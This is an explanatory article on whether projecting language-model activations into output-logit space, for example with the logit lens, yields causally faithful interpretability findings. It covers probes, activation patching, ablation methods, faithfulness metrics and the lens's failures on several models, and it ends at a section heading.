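# Does projecting representations into output-logit space make interpretability findings more faithful to behaviour?

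## How a language model turns activations into words

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. In a language model, that computation runs on long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't read directly. One common way to interpret them is to use the matrix that the model applies to its last activation to produce a score for every word in its vocabulary. Multiplying an earlier activation by the same matrix also gives a ranking of words. The practice goes back to a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (2020), by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, and researchers now use the matrix, or refinements of it, to break activations into parts and decide which part to alter. The method is attractive because the model may not use a pattern found in the activations alone, whereas a pattern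 found through the output matrix has some connection to the output from the start. Experiments are needed to test whether that connection still matters much when someone alters the activation and observes what the model does.

### From a token to a probability

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a competent model continues with "Rome". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each. In the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 entries. Every token position then carries a vector of that length, called the residual stream, which the model updates as it processes the text. The vector at the last token, "in", matters most here because the model uses it to predict the next word.

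A language model of this kind is a transformer, a stack of layers (48 of them in the largest GPT-2), and each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, which is how the vector at "in" comes to carry anything about the Colosseum. A small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so the final vector is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, obtain by unrolling the layers one after another:

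h_final = h_0 + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2 + … + a_L + m_L

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, and a_1 and m_1 are what the attention and the MLP of layer 1 added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them deletes it.

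Two steps lead from the final vector to the scores. The first is normalization. In many current models it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant; GPT-2's version also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset. The second step is the unembedding, a fixed matrix W_U with one row per vocabulary token:

logits = W_U · norm(h_final)

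A token's logit is therefore the dot product of its row with the normalized vector, so "Rome" scores high when the vector points in a similar direction to the "Rome" row. Logit space is the space of vectors with one logit per token. In GPT-2 it has 50,257 dimensions, but the logits computed from a vector with 1,600 entries all lie in a subspace of at most 1,600 dimensions.

The softmax then turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of that fraction by e^c, which cancels. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 therefore give the same probabilities as logits of 102, 101 and 100, about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Logits have no absolute scale, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and only the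 gaps between them affect the probabilities. A change that raises all 50,257 logits by the same amount can look large in logit space but leave the model's behaviour unchanged. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, avoid this problem by subtracting the average logit before they measure anything.

Normalization causes a smaller problem. Its divisor depends on the whole vector, so the logits are not quite a sum of separate contributions. McGrath and colleagues fix the divisor at its value from the ordinary run. This makes the sum exact for that run, so one can calculate how much the attention in layer 20 added to the logit for "Rome". If an experimenter then changes the vector, the sum becomes approximate because the divisor changes too.

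### Directions, bases and variance

A direction is an arrow u of length one in the space of residual-stream activations. The position of an activation h along it is the dot product u·h. If activations had only two entries, each would be a dot on a sheet of paper, and a direction would be an arrow from the centre of the sheet. We could find a dot's position by dropping it at a right angle onto the line through the arrow and measuring how far along it lands. Two arrows at right angles make a basis, because the two positions together determine where the dot is. Rotating both arrows by thirty degrees changes these numbers without moving the dots.

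Real models allow the same freedom in choosing axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Nothing in the stream itself marks one set of axes as the right one, so the researcher needs some criterion for choosing.

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. The variance along a direction is the average squared distance of the activations' coordinates in that direction from their mean. If the activations form a cigar-shaped cloud, the first principal component runs along the cigar and the second runs across it. For a unit vector u, the variance is uᵀCu, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. PCA picks the u with the largest variance, then the direction with the most variance at right angles to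 the first, and so on until no dimensions are left.

Suppose the sheet-of-paper example also has an unembedding, whose row for "Rome" is (0, 1) and whose row for "Paris" is (0, −1). The dots have a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, so the first component is horizontal and accounts for 90 per cent of the total. Ignoring normalization, the gap between the two logits is twice the vertical coordinate, so the horizontal coordinate has no effect on whether the model answers Rome or Paris. An output-aligned basis, meaning a set of directions chosen or weighted by their effect on the logits, would put the vertical direction first. However, the example favours such a basis because it has no layers between the dots and the unembedding.

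### Changing an activation and measuring the result

The usual measure of how far an intervention has moved a model's predictions is the KL divergence. For an original distribution p and a changed one q, it is the sum over tokens of p·log(p/q). It is zero when the two agree and grows large when q gives little probability to a token that is likely under p. The order of p and q matters, so it is not a distance, as nostalgebraist acknowledged after readers objected to a plot. For example, the divergence is 0.37 from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) and 0.51 in the other direction. A narrower measure is the difference between two logits, say "Rome" minus "Paris", which doesn't change when both rise equally.

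Ablation means removing part of an activation and checking how the output changes. The experimenter can set a component to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to the value it took on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. To ablate a single direction, given by a unit vector u, the experimenter subtracts the activation's projection onto u, which leaves h − (u·h)u.

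Activation patching is more targeted. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. What the experimenter can find depends on the other prompt. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" keeps the landmark and changes the language, so it picks out different parts of the model. The experimenter can also patch along a single direction u, replacing only the activation's component along u with the component from the other run.

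Steering adds a direction u to the activation h, instead of removing or swapping a direction. The activation becomes h + αu, where α sets the strength, and the experimenter examines the sentences the model then writes. The effect on behaviour can range from a shifted probability to a different answer.

These changes reach the output by two routes. The direct effect passes through the residual stream to the unembedding, with the outputs of all later layers held at what they would have been without the change. The indirect effect goes through later layers or later token positions that respond to the change. With the normalization divisor fixed, the two add up to the total effect on a logit. McGrath and colleagues show that multiplying a layer's output by the unembedding closely approximates the direct effect and leaves out the indirect effect, which is a severe limitation in some cases. For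 example, anything a layer writes at the token "Colosseum" can influence the word after "in" only if attention carries it to the position of "in", so its direct effect on that word is zero however much the answer depends on it.

### Three uses of a projection

Researchers project into logit space for distinct purposes. They may want to read an activation as words. The oldest tool for this is the logit lens, which applies W_U to an intermediate activation with no further adjustment. They may also want to split an activation into a few parts, each associated with a word. Or they may want a direction to intervene on, by ablating, patching or steering along it.

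The Jacobian lens can be used to read a direction, split it into parts, or intervene on an activation. It estimates how a change at some layer affects the output on average, which gives one direction per vocabulary token. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes the first two uses. It reads a direction by ranking tokens by the inner product between that direction and each token's, and splits it by approximating it as a sum of a small number of token directions with nonnegative weights. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also use it to intervene. They swap an activation's readings on two token directions and leave everything orthogonal to both directions unchanged.

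Each use needs different evidence. A readout can correctly describe what an activation contains even if no later layer uses that content. A split has the further problem that there are far more token directions than dimensions, so many different sums fit the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among these sums requires a criterion besides fit, and they use sparsity. Only an intervention directly tests whether the model's output responds to a change in the activation.

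Suppose two methods read, split or choose directions in the same layer of the same model, but only one is tied to the unembedding. Each method's findings imply a prediction about how the model will respond if someone changes what the method found. The question is whether the tied method's predictions are more accurate. This is a question about causal faithfulness, which has several competing measures, and the answer may well differ from one use to another.

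### Why the tie might help, and why it might not

One reason for optimism about projecting into logit space comes from how language models are trained. Pretraining scores a model only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient, which determines the direction each weight moves, is computed backwards from the logits through W_U to the rest of the model, so it would not reinforce a pattern of activation that had no influence on any logit. Nostalgebraist adds two reasons why middle layers should also share the last layer's coordinates. Layers add to the vector instead of rewriting it, so what is already there stays in place by default. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one.

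An activation can affect the logits at later positions as well as its own. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) divides the training signal that shapes an activation into three parts. The first comes through the activation from the prediction of the very next token. The second comes from later predictions, whose attention heads attend to the activation. The third does not pass through the activation but still changes it, because every position uses the same weights. The paper measures each part in a transformer trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, which learns to track the state of the board. For squares with no bearing on the next legal move, the next-token signal contributed nothing distinguishable from zero (a 95 per cent interval of −4.69 to 2.74). The signal from later predictions contributed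 between 0.55 and 3.05, and the signal through shared weights between 2.93 and 9.91. The model therefore represents those squares without any detectable contribution from the prediction made at that position, so there is little reason to expect the unembedding to pick them out there.

How much large language models prepare for later tokens is less settled. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu et al., 2024) found little sign of such preparation in models the size of GPT-2, but more as model size increased. If that trend holds, small models are a poor guide to how far we can trust the unembedding in large ones.

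Elhage and colleagues ran PCA on the embedding and unembedding matrices of their larger models and found that both occupy a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. That leaves most of the space free for layers to pass information to later layers. A direction in that free space can have almost no direct effect on any logit and still determine the model's answer, if a later layer reads it and raises the logit for "Rome".

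This objection is stronger for some layers than for others. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped the layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B one at a time on ten school mathematics problems and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. Skipping a layer in the first half greatly affected later layers and later tokens. Skipping one in the second half affected them little, apart from a few layers at the very top, but affected the prediction of the current token just as much. The logit lens readout also starts to approach the model's final prediction at about the midpoint. The claim that most layers prepare information for later layers therefore describes the first half of that model reasonably well but the second half poorly, so a projection to logits should be most likely to work in the second half.

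McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. Ablating early layers had a large total effect on the answer but almost no direct effect, while ablating the last layers had only a direct effect. Ranking the model's layers by direct projection to the logits would therefore put the early ones near the bottom.

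## How to test whether a finding is faithful to behaviour

Suppose a researcher reports that a direction in layer 20 represents the city where a landmark stands. The city may be decodable, meaning that an activation's position along the direction is enough to identify the city. The reading may also agree with the model's final prediction. For example, a lens, which reads an intermediate activation as a ranking of vocabulary tokens, may already rank "Rome" first at layer 20 when the model goes on to answer "Rome". Even if both are true, the finding is causally faithful only if changing the activation along the direction changes the answer as the finding predicts.

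A lens can match the model's final output without reflecting how the model computes it, so agreement between the two doesn't establish faithfulness. Researchers usually measure agreement as the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's, and a lens with trained parameters can lower that divergence by exploiting correlations the model doesn't use. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, warn that such a lens may rely on directions that merely predict what later layers will bring in from other tokens. Suppose the activation at "in" carries only a general sense of ancient monuments at layer 20, and attention brings in "Rome" from the position of "Colosseum" at layer 30. A lens trained on enough text could learn to map "ancient monument" to "Rome", although the model never does. Disagreement proves little either, since an early layer can determine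 the answer through later layers without yet resembling it.

### Probes that decode well and change nothing

A probe is a linear map that predicts some quantity from activations. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested how far a probe's accuracy can diverge from its causal faithfulness. They gave Meta's Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", took the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name, and looked for a direction that represents the birth year. One probe used ordinary least squares (OLS), which minimizes only the squared prediction error. Others used ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. For comparison, they ran distributed alignment search (DAS), which does not optimize for decoding and instead adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the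 output.

Each direction was tested on two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, by replacing the component of the first person's activation along that direction with the second person's. If the model uses the direction for birth years, its expected decade (the average of the ten possible digits, weighted by their probabilities) should move to the second person's decade.

| Direction | Decoding error | Error after the swap | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
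|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Best ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The best decoder of the three had no causal effect, since its error of 13.7 is the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe roughly halved the error and came close to DAS, which was trained on that objective. Both the ridge probe and DAS fall well short of full control.

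The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along a principal component of the activations with variance σ², the weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the birth year, n is the number of prompts, and λ = 0 gives OLS. A component with no real relation to the birth year still has a small covariance in any finite sample, typically about σ/√n when the target has variance one. With 8,000 prompts and σ = 0.01, that is about 0.0001, and dividing by a variance of 0.0001 turns it into a weight of about 1.1. A component with a variance of 4 and a genuine covariance of 1 gets a weight of only 0.25. The best ridge penalty on Llama, λ = 10,000, adds 1.25 to both divisors, which cuts the spurious weight to about 0.0001 and the genuine one only to 0.19.

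Testing the probe on new prompts would have revealed the problem here, because the OLS error rose from 0.05 on training prompts to 0.38 on held-out ones. The same test wouldn't have revealed it in the paper's other experiment, on a four-layer transformer that predicts the output of a three-state random process. There the OLS probe decoded held-out sequences with about a tenth of the ridge probe's error, but steering with it still had almost no effect.

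Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by its intervention error, so their result supports combining regularization with a causal test, not regularization alone. They also tested only one large language model. Still, any lens that fits a matrix to activations could have the same fault.

### The measures and their formulas

The simplest causal measure asks how much the output changes when a direction disappears. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, define the influence of a unit vector u as

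σ(u; f) = E_h[ KL( f(h) ‖ f(r(h, u)) ) ]

where r(h, u) is the activation after mean ablation of u. The function f turns an activation into a distribution over tokens, and it can be either the lens or the remaining layers of the model. Computing the influence both ways for many directions shows whether those that matter to the lens also matter to the model. Li and Janson call the correlation between the two sets of numbers the magnitude correlation.

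Two outputs can change by the same amount in different ways, with the lens moving towards "Paris" and the model towards "London". Stimulus-response alignment checks for this. Let s_i be the change in token i's log-probability under the lens after an intervention, and r_i the change under the full model. The alignment is then

Σ w_i (s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √( Σ w_i (s_i − s̄)² · Σ w_i (r_i − r̄)² )

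where w_i is the probability the model originally gave token i, and s̄ and r̄ are averages with those weights. Belrose and colleagues call this quantity the Aitchison similarity, after the statistician whose geometry of proportions it uses. With these weights it is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two sets of changes, with likely tokens counting for more. It runs from −1 to 1 and is blind to size. If the model's log-probabilities all move in the same proportions as the lens's but a hundredth as far, the alignment is still 1, so it needs the influence beside it.

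Swap success applies when a finding predicts a specific new answer:

swap success = (number of swaps after which the top token is the predicted one) / (number of swaps)

The swap can exchange an activation's readings on two token directions, as in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, or patch in a component from another prompt. In the patching literature the name is interchange intervention accuracy. A softer version tracks the gap between two logits. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use it on sentences that break off just before a name. In one of them, Mary and John visit a store and John then hands some milk to somebody, and GPT-2 small correctly continues with "Mary". Their measure is

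1 − (gap after the patch) / (gap before the patch)

where the gap is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is 0 if nothing changes and 100 per cent if the two names end up level.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this number can be high even when behaviour hasn't changed. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the measure is about 50 per cent, but the model still answers "Mary". Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components often contribute to the same task, so one that reliably closes half the gap matters even if it never changes an answer alone. In their data the logit gap averages 3.5, which is odds of about 33 to 1, so halving it is a substantial shift. Studies can easily report both the share of the gap closed and how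 often the answer changes.

Some prompts have a known intermediate step. To continue "The currency of the country where the Colosseum stands is", a model plausibly has to arrive at "Italy" on the way. Top-k recovery is the share of such prompts on which the lens ranks the intermediate word among its first k tokens:

recovery at k = (number of prompts where the rank of the intermediate word ≤ k) / (number of prompts)

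Checking whether a word appears among the top ten projected tokens measures only whether it can be decoded from the representation. The probability of a chance hit also depends on how many places the researcher searches. A random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens puts "Italy" in the top ten about once in 5,000 tries, but the chance rises to about 9 per cent if a hit counts at any of ten positions in any of 48 layers. Related words that play no part in the answer, such as "Greece", make a stricter baseline than random words.

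For steering, the relevant output is the whole text the model writes:

steering effect at strength α = E[ g(text written with h + αu) ] − E[ g(text written with h) ]

Here g scores a complete answer, for example 1 if it places the Colosseum in Paris and 0 otherwise. The test also needs a separate fluency score, because a model that repeats "Paris" endlessly may get the top score on g.

### Running the test

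The experimenter first writes down what should change and what should stay the same if the finding is true. If a direction represents a landmark's city, swapping "Rome" for "Paris" along that direction should also change the answer about the local language from Italian to French, but not the answer about the building's age. A prediction this specific is much less likely to come true by chance than "the output will change".

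The size of an intervention matters as much as its direction. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so pushing an activation three times as far produces about nine times the divergence, whatever the direction represents. Mean ablation moves activations further along directions with high variance, which favours those directions in any ranking by influence. To compare two methods, the experimenter can move the activation the same distance along each direction, or plot the effect against the distance. It is worth both moving equal distances and patching in values from real inputs, because each has a limitation. Moving equal distances measures the model's sensitivity to each direction, but may push an activation to values that never occur in practice. Patching avoids extreme coordinates, though the patched value and the rest of the activation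 can still form a combination that doesn't occur on real inputs.

Random directions of the same size then provide a baseline. A baseline of zero would be too low, because even unimportant directions can have some effect. In the 18th layer of Pythia 410M, Belrose and colleagues found that erasing even the least influential of the directions they extracted changed the output by at least 0.002 bits. Uniformly random directions are easy to beat, however, because in a stream with 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, a random unit vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.03 with any given direction. Directions for unrelated tokens, or random ones drawn to have the same variance as real activations, are a stricter baseline.

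The rest of the activation needs testing too. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the effect of patching any part of an activation with the effect of patching the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and g the gradient of the logit gap with respect to the activation. For small changes, patching the whole activation moves the gap by g·Δ, and patching only along a unit vector u moves it by (g·u)(u·Δ). The effects of orthogonal parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole. With g = (1, −1) and Δ = (3, 2), patching the whole activation moves the gap by 1, while patching the first coordinate alone moves it by 3 and the second by −2. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole because the rest moves the gap in the opposite direction.

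Directions trained to have a large effect often have a larger effect than replacing the whole activation. On a film-review task, DAS directions in the last layer's output had between 2.0 and 4.8 times the effect of replacing the entire input, across six small models. The excess mostly disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, from cross-entropy to a squared error that targeted the effect of the full replacement. An effect larger than that of the whole activation therefore doesn't indicate a cleaner finding.

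Finally, the model should write complete answers to prompts that were not used to choose the direction. The next token can change, but the model can then correct itself a sentence later. The next token can also stay the same while the rest of the answer changes, because attention carries information from the altered activation to later positions.

### How the choice of ablation changes the verdict

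The measured importance of a direction depends on the value that replaces the activation's coordinate along it. Suppose that coordinate is near 50 on every input and varies by about 1. Mean ablation shifts it by about 1, while zero ablation shifts it by about 50 and may wreck the output, even though the coordinate barely differs between inputs. Resampling the coordinate from a random input gives a realistic value, but that value may be inconsistent with the rest of the activation.

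Li and Janson separate two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat one input as another or leaves it with a combination it never met in training. Only deletion shows how much the model needed the original. To reduce spoofing, their optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least harm:

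a* = argmin_a E_x[ KL( M(x) ‖ M(x with the component set to a) ) ]

No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant does. Resampling averages the damage over many constants, and an average can't be lower than the minimum.

On the Mary and John task, optimal ablation of the median component of GPT-2 small caused 33 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 11 per cent as much as zero ablation. Most of the damage measured with the older methods was therefore due to spoofing. The methods also ranked components differently. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that of counterfactual ablation, which takes values from a matched sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resampling ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

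The choice of ablation can even reverse a judgement about a finding. Researchers had earlier identified by hand the connections in GPT-2 small that perform this task. When everything else was removed by mean, resampling or counterfactual ablation, an automatic search found smaller sets of connections with 84 to 85 per cent less damage, which makes the manual account look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best set of equal size improved on the manual one by only 29 per cent. Anyone comparing two lenses should use the same ablation for both and check that a second ablation ranks them in the same order.

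### The dispute over patching a single direction

Makelov and colleagues argue that patching along one direction can produce the predicted answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest case is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output equals x. The first hidden value varies with the input but has no connection to the output, while the second is connected but dormant, since it is always 0. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the diagonal between these two values uses variation in the first to activate the second. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, as it would if the input itself had been replaced.

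They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model decides between Mary and John using the order in which the names appeared. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information, and heads in layers 9 and 10 read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies in between. Earlier work had found no significant role for it, but DAS found a direction in its hidden activations that closed 46.7 per cent of the logit gap. Patching the MLP's entire hidden activation gave −8 per cent, slightly strengthening the original answer. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the hidden activation have no effect on the MLP's output. After the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the patch closed only 13.5 per cent of the gap. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

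A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It closed 140.7 per cent of the gap, and 127.5 per cent after they removed the part that the main name-copying heads cannot read. Both figures still exceed the 123.6 per cent from patching the whole residual stream, as Tanyel and Ayvaz would expect of a direction trained for a large effect.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They see these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and they argue that the test for an illusion also classifies good directions as illusions. In the small network, the third hidden value plainly carries the signal, but removing its disconnected part and patching along the rest gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5. However, the output is 1.8 only because the shortened vector was not rescaled. Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires a vector of length one, and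 rescaling to that length gives 5 again. The diagonal direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in that hidden layer affects the output. The small network therefore can't show that the test separates good directions from bad ones, and Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in that example.

Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction flipped the answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In an experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may do no more than return the other answer. That objection doesn't apply to the Mary and John result, which Makelov and colleagues tested with new names and sentence templates.

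The two groups disagree more about terminology than about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues reran the search and also found that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. Swap success was 4 per cent there, against 70 per cent in the residual stream. The most useful evidence is the comparison between patching the single direction (46.7 per cent) and patching the full MLP activation (−8 per cent), because it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of an illusion. An experimenter who patched only the single direction would have credited the MLP with a role that its full activation doesn't play.

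### When a causal test is too easy to pass

DAS searches over linear directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, let the search use any invertible function of the activations instead. They prove that, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some such function makes the network appear to implement the algorithm. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, including that different inputs always produce different activations and that each layer can lead to every possible output.

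The problem also arises in practice. On the Mary and John task, flexible functions reached 100 per cent swap success on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The success of linear maps followed the real model's progress more closely and was nearly perfect only once training had finished, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled argument for preferring linear maps for that reason. When the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, the flexible functions' success rate fell to a low level.

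High swap success is therefore weaker evidence when the search for a direction was less restricted. A researcher can easily check whether the search could have succeeded anyway by testing held-out names and a copy of the model with random weights. Directions taken straight from the unembedding have an advantage because the model's weights fix them before any intervention, whereas DAS directions are trained on the outcome that the test measures. This advantage shrinks if the researcher tries many layers, positions and intervention strengths and reports the best result.

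## Applying the unembedding directly with the logit lens

The logit lens uses only weights that the model already has, so it can't overfit to a dataset the way a probe can. It treats the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one. To apply it at layer 20 to the prompt "The Colosseum is in", one runs the model normally, saves the vector at the last token, applies the model's final normalization, multiplies by the unembedding and sorts the scores:

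lens(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

The top token is what the model would predict if it stopped after layer ℓ. Repeating the calculation at every layer gives one prediction per layer, and the last is the model's actual prediction.

On GPT-2, these columns usually reach a sensible word well before the last layer. In the examples from *interpreting GPT*, the lens completes "GPT-3, an aut" with "oreceptor" at first, then with the correct "oregressive" in later layers. After "model with 175", its guess changes from "million" to a comma, although the text continues with "billion". The lens therefore tracks the model's own prediction, including its mistakes. The earliest layers give nonsense or simple guesses, and almost never the input token.

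Another prompt from the post contains "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" the second time, but the lens ranks the word low until the last few layers. Before then, either attention hasn't brought "plasma" to that position, or the activation holds it in a form that the unembedding doesn't pick up. The lens can't distinguish these cases. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to such tools for non-experts, also warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

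### What the lens leaves out

Let u_k be everything that layer k adds to the residual stream. The model's logits are then

W_U · norm(h_ℓ + u_(ℓ+1) + … + u_L)

and Belrose and colleagues point out that the logit lens is this expression with every later update set to zero. In other words, it is a zero ablation of all the remaining layers at once, so it also drops whatever those layers add to every input. If they always lower the logit of some rare token by 5, the lens omits that correction, and the token may appear near the top at every position, whatever the text is about.

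*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that the method also assumes every layer uses the final layer's coordinates. Nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vector at each layer, which would make the lens useless. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the unembedding row for "Rome" is (0, 1) and the row for "Paris" is (0, −1). If layer 20 represents Rome as (1, 0), the lens gives both cities a score of 0. A later layer can change the coordinates by adding (−1, 1), which gives (0, 1) and makes the model answer "Rome", but the lens drops that update.

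Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, give a formal account of the omission. Their paper appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*. A jet is an operator that turns a function into its truncated Taylor series around a chosen point. Let D(x) = W_U · norm(x) be the model's last step. Expanding D around h_ℓ and evaluating the series at the final vector h_L gives

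D(h_L) = D(h_ℓ) + D′(h_ℓ)(h_L − h_ℓ) + higher-order terms

The logit lens keeps only the first term, so it is the zeroth-order jet. The remainder is exactly W_U · [norm(h_L) − norm(h_ℓ)]. Chen and colleagues generalize the lens with one version that keeps more terms around h_ℓ and another that expands around each layer's separate contribution.

However, the first-order term contains h_L − h_ℓ, the sum of the later updates, so a higher-order version no longer describes what one could predict from layer ℓ alone. Chen and colleagues also warn that the remainder need not vanish as the order rises, and they treat their expansions as rewritings of a computation rather than approximations to it. The theory identifies what the lens omits but doesn't guarantee that the omitted part is small.

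### Failures on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

The omitted part was large in several models released soon after GPT-2. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI. The proposed fix, running the model's last layer on the intermediate vector before unembedding it, helped only partly. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

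Belrose and colleagues also had trouble with BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers of both models, the logit lens's top token was often the input token. On the Colosseum prompt, the logit lens would then return "in", which reveals nothing about the token the model will output.

Readable output from the lens can still be systematically wrong. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the lens gives each token over a large body of text, did the same for the model's final predictions, and computed the KL divergence from the final averages to the lens averages. An unbiased lens would score zero. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was about 4 to 5 bits, so the final layer's probability for a token exceeded the lens's by a factor of 16 to 32 on a geometric average. By the same measure, the final predictions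 of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

This bias makes it risky to interpret the sequence of readouts as a model updating its beliefs. A rational reasoner's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction that an observer can predict. If the lens always underrates "the" at layer 15, we can predict that its probability will rise in later layers, whatever the prompt is. A researcher who sees the probability of "Rome" rise between layers 15 and 25 should check whether it also rises on texts unrelated to Italy.

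### Outlier dimensions and drifting coordinates

Belrose and colleagues attribute the failures partly to a few dimensions of the residual stream that have extremely high variance and appear in only some layers. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two such dimensions, which dominate the covariance matrix of the activations.

A rough calculation shows how one such dimension can spoil a readout. Suppose a vector has 1,599 entries of size 1 and a single entry of 100. Its root mean square is about 2.7, so normalization divides every entry by 2.7. This shrinks the logit gaps produced by the ordinary entries by the same factor, and leaves the outlier at about 37. The outlier then adds 37 times the matching entry of W_U to each token's logit, which favours the same tokens on every input. If later layers normally remove the outlier, the unembedding was never trained to handle it.

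Outliers are only part of the explanation. After Belrose and colleagues excluded the two outlier dimensions, the covariance matrices of different layers still became less alike as the distance between the layers grew. The covariance matrix also often changes sharply at the final layer. The logit lens should therefore work worst on early layers, but a layer close to the end can also use different coordinates from those the unembedding is trained to decode.

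### Results on newer models

The logit lens is not reliably better or worse on more recent models. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applies it to two models that take speech as input. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the lens's accuracy reaches 40 per cent in the middle layers and approaches 100 per cent after layer 21. In Kimi-Audio, it is zero before layer 19 and then rises almost as high within a few layers.

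*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a measure of signal strength computed from logit-lens readouts. The measure peaks clearly at layer 13 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B but is flat from layer 0 to layer 33 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the lens does not show where the signal develops in that model. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) avoided the raw lens because intermediate layers may not share the final layer's subspace. They instead used a trained alternative for four models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3 8B.

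Anyone who wants to use the lens on a new model should therefore first plot its agreement with the final output at every layer.

### English words in the middle of Llama 2

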